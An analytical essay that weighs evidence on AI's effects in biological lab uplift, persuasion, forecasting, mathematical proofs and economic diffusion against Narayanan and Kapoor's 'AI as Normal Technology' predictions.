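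### Why AI helped so little

Tacit knowledge explains part of the outcome. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. People in the AI group also lost confidence in AI's usefulness over the eight weeks. However, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. This result supports Jia and colleagues.

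Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) put more of the blame on the models in a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they read the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, in which participants had to work out at a computer which materials to combine before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a method that could work. Poor manual skill therefore explains less of the gap between the 56 and the 12 of them who finished the task than the original count suggested.

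The success rate at the manual stage was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 21%. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful workers, so the others might have done worse at this stage even with perfect advice. Still, Hong and colleagues had independently noticed that the models often gave wrong advice on this task, and completing it was the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group fell behind.

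It matters why participants failed, because a model's wrong advice is easier to fix than a novice's poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect a new trial might find more uplift. Nobody has published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the central question of how much they help a novice do real laboratory work remains unanswered.

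### Anthropic's two thresholds

Without that measurement, AI companies have to decide how to release their models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. CB-1 is close to the claim about novices. CB-2 is less demanding than the claim that experts could do what no one could before, because the model only has to replace specialists who already exist.

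Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave novices dangerous help, according to its *System card* (2025). It has treated later models similarly. In June 2026 it assumed that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, though it conceded that it was hard to be sure. This precaution is not a measurement of what novices can do.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biological research. In September it reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1.

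The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If specialists had no advantage, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with AI having closed the gap. But there were only six teams, and the exercise did not measure uplift directly because none of them worked without AI. When Anthropic repeated it with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

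Anthropic also asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemists gave it 0, and no expert has yet given any model the top rating. The reviewers complained that the model had few new ideas and presented guesses as figures. People tended to carry such errors forward unless they knew how to challenge the model. A model with this fault helps experts more than novices, which fits the results of the laboratory trial.

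Outsiders have checked parts of this work. The consulting firm Deloitte ran a panel that tested Mythos 5, Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, and independent experts graded the plans. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic also works with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. But Anthropic itself makes the final judgments about the thresholds, and its September account includes no outside verdict on them, whereas METR did review its claims about AI research. Anthropic has a reason to overstate the danger, because a frightening model attracts attention, and a reason to understate it, because crossing a threshold brings expensive restrictions. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab late in 2026 to help prevent such misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from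 OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab would have a conflict of interest if it began to judge the two companies' models.

### What experts might gain

Specialised models trained on genetic data instead of ordinary text are the most likely to provide a biological ability that nobody had before. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that such models had designed complete, working genomes for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria but are no danger to people. Expert biologists had to build and test them. The result does not show that biologists could not have made comparable viruses by other means.

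General models may also contribute new ideas. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and reported that the model introduced a new mechanism. This kind of help is for people who already run a laboratory, and no published randomised trial has measured how much AI improves their laboratory work.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that models like Claude have a fairly limited net effect on biological risk today, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*. He expects this could change as the specialised models develop. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The evidence that AI speeds up planning by trained people is currently stronger than the evidence that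 it makes untrained people a threat. The most immediate concern is therefore a group that already has some skill and a laboratory. Fewer people are in that position than have an internet connection, but they have fewer obstacles left to overcome.

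## Persuasion, forecasting and mathematics

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks at which AI will far outperform people. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes this view testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They allow the trained people to work in teams and use simple automated tools, which makes them harder for an AI to beat.

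Both predictions rest on irreducible error, the part of a person's failures that is due to chance and that no amount of skill can remove. The idea is easiest to see in forecasting. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

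q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who says 80% has an average error of 0.22, and someone who says 50% has 0.25. The 0.21 is irreducible, so skill can reduce only the error above it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human forecasters have already made this excess error small, so even a far more capable AI could not do much better.

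The weak point is that q depends on what the forecaster knows. A newspaper reader may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who has seen early counts from half the districts may give the same candidate 95%. An AI may therefore lower the limit itself by reading more than any person can.

The two authors also admit that their predictions are imprecise. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading or poor calibration when forecasting (a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time). If an AI beat humans at persuasion only because it never got tired of arguing, they could reasonably say that their prediction was not meant to cover that case.

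### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AISI, the British government institute, supported the work and employs several of the researchers. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages with a person or an AI model arguing for the proposal, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

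| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

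The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders had told them false things.

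This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that speed seldom matters in real work, because here it may account for the whole difference. But the experiment slowed people artificially. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they also stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with prepared answers could send long, factual messages quickly. The prediction allows for simple tools of that kind, so a fairer test would let the debaters use them.

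Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The initial effect would matter to a party that writes to voters the day before an election, but someone trying to change a country's opinions for good would have to keep repeating the conversations. They would also have to recruit participants, and few people will argue about policy with a stranger for 14 minutes without being paid.

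### Is a donation against self-interest?

In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect of either.

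Giving away money is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider on a screen. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, in which an AI tried to talk people into giving up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so a donation is weak evidence that an AI could get someone to do something harmful. The objection applies at least as well to a £1 bonus, since a participant who gives 21 pence to a children's charity and is glad she did has not acted against her own interest in any ordinary sense.

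**The prediction about persuasion is untested as worded.** A test would have to measure whether people can be persuaded to do something they later judge left them worse off, such as buying a worthless investment or revealing a password. Researchers could compare an AI with experienced salespeople and secretly plan to refund any money participants spend.

The reasoning behind it, that trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, has held up less well. An AI moved opinions about 55% further than elite debaters did, so even the best human persuaders were well short of that limit, at least in written conversation with strangers.

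### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict building data centres. The most points went to those who were closest to the right answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning system in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing.

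The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had already described such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests, even though its author is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds these systems, and so has a reason to advertise them.

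How good AI looks at forecasting depends on whom it is compared with. It clearly beats the general public. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025.

AI is roughly tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute, which runs the test, has to extrapolate from them to newer questions. It warned that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and that its results are more consistent with a tie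 than with an AI victory.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although randomised trials show that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions teams.

Teams of people have kept their lead over AI in every test. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarterly contests run by Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the margins was small enough to be chance. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* shows professionals ahead again in a tournament that ran from January to April 2026. All of these contests took place before AI won the cup, so people may have lost their lead since.

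Prediction markets, where prices combine the bets of many people, complicate the comparison between AI and superforecasters. ForecastBench takes about half its questions from markets and forecasting sites and shows entrants the current price. An entrant can do well by copying that price. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price. So when an AI and the superforecasters tie on these questions, it may be because both stayed close to the market price.

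Few of the questions are geopolitical. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The closest match to Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which covers 16 American elections. The day before the vote, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket, a prediction market, had 0.101. The sample is small, and about two-fifths of the difference comes from Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. The comparison suggests that skilled people can still predict elections better than a crowd, but it did not include an AI system.

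**The forecasting prediction has held so far**, although nobody has tested the newest systems against a good team of human forecasters on geopolitical questions. AI matching such a team would not refute it, because if humans are near the limit of accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. The prediction would fail if AI overtook such a team by a clear margin and stayed ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old human baseline.

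Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, makes the stronger claim that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the researchers its author consulted thought AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Policymakers need answers to this kind of question because they want to know what a decision would change.

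Even without greater accuracy, AI lets more people get good forecasts. The Hindustan Times article reports that a team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A charity that could not afford one professional forecast can now buy hundreds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about accuracy and does not cover this wider access.

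### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the solution to each since 2000. The institute recognises a solution to only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which a person proved without AI.

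The forecast soon looked too low. In September Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced the same day that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, that also includes an outside force.

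On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with computer-checked proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can yet be counted as established theorems. More than six weeks later, in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, Engadget still expected confirmation of the October results to take time.

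On 20 November, Alpöge made a larger claim, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it implies that prime numbers are spread as evenly as possible. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Mathematicians have proved many other theorems by assuming a more general version of the hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method proves that version too.

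Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a comparable result in an easier field that resembles the arithmetic of whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Alpöge's claim that he replaced this technique with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

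### What has been checked

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean files, about 175,000 of them. He said a version in ordinary mathematical prose existed, but that it was more than 250,000 pages long and nobody could read it. Reports then differed on how far the claim had been confirmed, partly because confirming it requires checking several things.

The simplest question is whether Lean accepts the files, and Alpöge says it does. An independent project began its own run on 20 November and had not finished that morning, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

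People also have to check that the theorem in the files is really the Riemann hypothesis. Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated. If a definition accidentally left out the difficult cases, Lean would accept a correct proof of something much easier. Reviewers must also look for hidden assumptions and unfinished steps. Hindustan Times said this would probably take weeks, while Scientific American said it should be quick.

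Engadget reported on 21 November that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, had told the New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. This is strong support from an expert with no stake in the claim, but it is one person's judgement, given within about a day. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, but this is only weak evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

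On the evidence available by 21 November, the proof was probably correct, but no outsider had reported checking all of it, and not even Alpöge fully understood it. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, and this one will not do that until somebody rewrites it. The hypothesis has no immediate practical use, so the ability to prove it would be remarkable but would give its owner very little power.

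### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

A model can learn and search quickly in mathematics because checking its attempts takes a computer little time. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof each time it tries. With 30,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If checking an attempt takes a minute, a thousand computers can check them all in half an hour. But if each attempt needed a six-week laboratory experiment, a laboratory running a hundred at once would take about 35 years.

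Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with two older systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned within hours to beat every human chess player by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising and collecting data, but they took over two decades to develop. A mistake can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of practice only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars.

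Forecasting falls between the two. A developer can erase an AI's knowledge of recent events and have it predict them repeatedly, which no person can do. But information about the outcome can easily leak into these tests, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman forecasting. To avoid leaks, the developer has to test the AI on events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results.

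Success in mathematics is still some evidence about other fields. Now that language models have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, Telling the Future withdraws an earlier argument that they were unlikely to forecast well because they seemed unable to produce insights near the edge of human knowledge. That is reasonable, since easy checking helps a model find a good idea, but the model still has to generate it. The proofs don't show how a model performs where checking is slow, or where people disagree about what counts as a right answer.

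**The general prediction, that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks, has not failed.** Mathematical research may be joining chess as an exception, although Alpöge chose the approach himself, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with people who use AI. Written persuasion may become another, if AI still persuades better than people who can paste in prepared answers. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how many exceptions would refute the prediction, so critics and defenders can both keep claiming for some time that the evidence supports them.

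## How fast capability turns into economic change

A model that can prove theorems or write software makes a country richer only after people change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, however fast the models improve, because they think each stage between the laboratory and the economy has its own limit on how fast it can go.

### What slows each stage

In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs each stage with an example, a way to measure it and the factors that slow it down.

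| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Working once is easier than working reliably |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Reorganisation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changing firms, laws and habits |

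People often use a measure of one stage as evidence about another. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which is a measure of the first stage. A law firm gains only if the model also helps with work such as preparing court filings, where good lawyers disagree about strategy and answers can't be graded automatically.

Safety checks are slow for good reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made. A failure like that gives hospitals good reason to test the next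 tool for longer.

Unwritten knowledge slows the product stage. An insurance clerk may know which garage inflates its repair bills, although nobody has written it down. A model cannot learn this from training on the internet, and learning it at one insurer does not help at the next. Firms are also reluctant to share the data a model could learn from.

Errors also slow adoption. A travel agent program that gets 95 out of 100 bookings right makes an impressive demonstration, but a company that books 1,000 trips a month would have 50 wrong ones to sort out. Practice on real customers would improve the program, but as with self-driving cars, the harm from mistakes limits that practice.

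The last obstacle, redesigning the work itself, usually takes longest. The best-known case is electricity.

### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why productivity statistics were barely improving as computers spread. His precedent was the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s.

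A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and the owner had to put the machines where the belts could reach them. When electric motors arrived, most owners kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn each section of shaft, which drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but didn't change how the work was done.

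The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and a change to one department no longer stopped the whole plant. *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of this change between 1880 and 1930, also concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same equipment and workers.

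Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait before they switched to electricity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that it did not pay to replace a steam-era factory that still worked. Bought electricity was also expensive until the regional power companies' rates fell sharply during the First World War. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, with faster growth in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

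The history of electrification supports the claim that the gains come more from reorganisation than from the invention itself, but it is weaker evidence for how many years that takes. David and Wright attribute part of the surge to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices in about a decade and employers had to use labour better. A war and a change in immigration law therefore helped determine when the surge came. AI also runs on computers and networks that firms already own, so they don't have to wait for a building to wear out before adopting it. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David later defended the comparison between electrification and computerisation against sceptics who thought the two had little in common, but the same mechanism can run at different speeds.

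The change was also uneven. An economist who extrapolated from the first thirty years would have badly underestimated productivity growth in the 1920s, so weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence about productivity in 2040.

### The bottleneck formula

A little arithmetic explains why partial automation disappoints. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *s* of it by a factor *k*, so that part now takes s/k. The rest still takes 1 − s. The whole job therefore gets faster by a factor of

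1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A consultant might spend five hours interviewing clients and five hours writing a report. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the job takes 5.5 hours instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take five hours, which is twice as fast.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if k = 10 | Speed-up if k is unlimited |
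|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show the limits of splitting a calculation among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI and treats whatever is new about a task as the slow part. The formula's main weakness as a forecast is that it treats s as fixed, when the consultant might let an AI conduct some of the interviews or find that clients no longer want a report. Reorganising work in these ways raises s, and the table shows that this matters far more than a better model for the half of the job that is already fast.

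The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same idea to the whole economy. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such steps weak links. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so he estimates that an unlimited free supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

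How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If AI made a share s of all inputs unlimited and the rest stayed as they were, output in a standard weak-link model would rise by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports one of Jones's calculations, in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2, but with an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI, so a wide range of estimates is defensible even for the case where AI takes over all cognitive work.

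In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for weak links in the American economy since 1950. They calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving, 87% of the private business sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth therefore came mostly from automating more tasks, which raises s in the bottleneck formula. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary.

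They then simulated two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the broad historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but the weak links slow this process until the last of them disappear.

Critics who expect faster change mostly accept the model but dispute its dates. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026),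 Davidson and colleagues have built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation reaches new tasks fast enough. AI research is a special case, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that tasks only people can do may become the limit there too. The two sides therefore need evidence about how quickly AI takes on new tasks, since better scores on old tasks would do little to settle the dispute.

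### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

The most cited low forecast came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He started from ratings that implied AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments had found that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on a task. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving on each task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

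Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs the same year and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. This is about ten times the original estimate from the same kind of calculation, so the method does not favour either side.

Acemoglu's figure is now dated, because he took his inputs from the technology of 2023. The raters who judged which tasks AI could affect had chatbots in mind, not agents that work for hours. The 23% came from a study of image recognition, where firms often had to pay for a custom-built system, whereas one general model now serves many purposes. The cost savings came from early experiments on tasks such as writing and customer service. Hypothetically, if AI affected 15% of tasks and saved 20% of their cost, the gain would be 3% over ten years. Nobody has yet redone the measurements behind all three inputs with 2026 models.

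*Bridging Distant Ideas* points out that the available evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. AI may save less on harder tasks, which would lower the estimate. But the calculation leaves out new products and faster research, which were a large part of what earlier technologies contributed.

### Adoption and output so far

Headline adoption figures can mislead because they count someone who asks one question a month as a user. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

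The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption could be faster than this, since new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their growth than at the start. However, a firm can say yes without having changed much.

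Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own answers, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, though that interest would favor a rising profit figure.

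AI has gone further in programming than in any other occupation, and researchers can count what programmers produce. A study by He and colleagues found pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, at 2.09 times their baseline. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

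This is roughly what the bottleneck formula predicts. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release, and that even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, because the 180% increase in coding is the top of the range and more activity does not necessarily mean faster work. Still, anyone who measured only the code would have greatly overestimated the effect on users.

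The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They compare occupations, so something else that affected the same occupations could explain part of the gap, such as software companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* advises scepticism towards even the most robust early results, because lasting effects would take years to appear in the data and the technology keeps changing.

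Predictions about particular jobs have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when one part of a job is automated, the people who do the rest can become more valuable.

The best evidence that AI is changing the economy quickly is what customers pay for it. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026, The Business Times reported, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI, which suggests that existing customers are using far more of it. But the two companies' combined $105 billion equals only about a third of 1% of annual American output, and some of it comes from abroad.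 Revenue also measures what users spend on AI, and they may not yet have earned that back.

### Could AI install itself?

By some measures, AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chatbots are free while computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores hours of use. Both points are fair, but the price difference is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster.

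The more important argument for fast change is that AI could remove the human delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would one day take on a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm much as a new employee does. It would read the old emails, sit in on meetings and write the software that connects it to the accounts. It would ask the insurer's clerk what she knows about the garage, so the insurer would not need a project to record it.

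Such a system would greatly shorten the product and adoption stages, and a new firm built around it would have no old habits to change. It would do less about the other obstacles. A regulator would still want evidence before letting it prescribe drugs, and a bank would still have to decide who pays for the system's mistakes. To learn a company's unwritten knowledge, it would also need access to nearly everything, contrary to the least-privilege rule that security engineers recommend. After the attack on Hugging Face, a careful company might well refuse to grant that access.

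Most forecasters expect economic change to keep lagging behind capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in capability by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveyed AI researchers forecast machines that outperform people at every task for 2047 and the full automation of labour for 2116. The wording of the questions probably explains part of this 69-year gap, since rephrasing a single question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, but it can't explain all of it.

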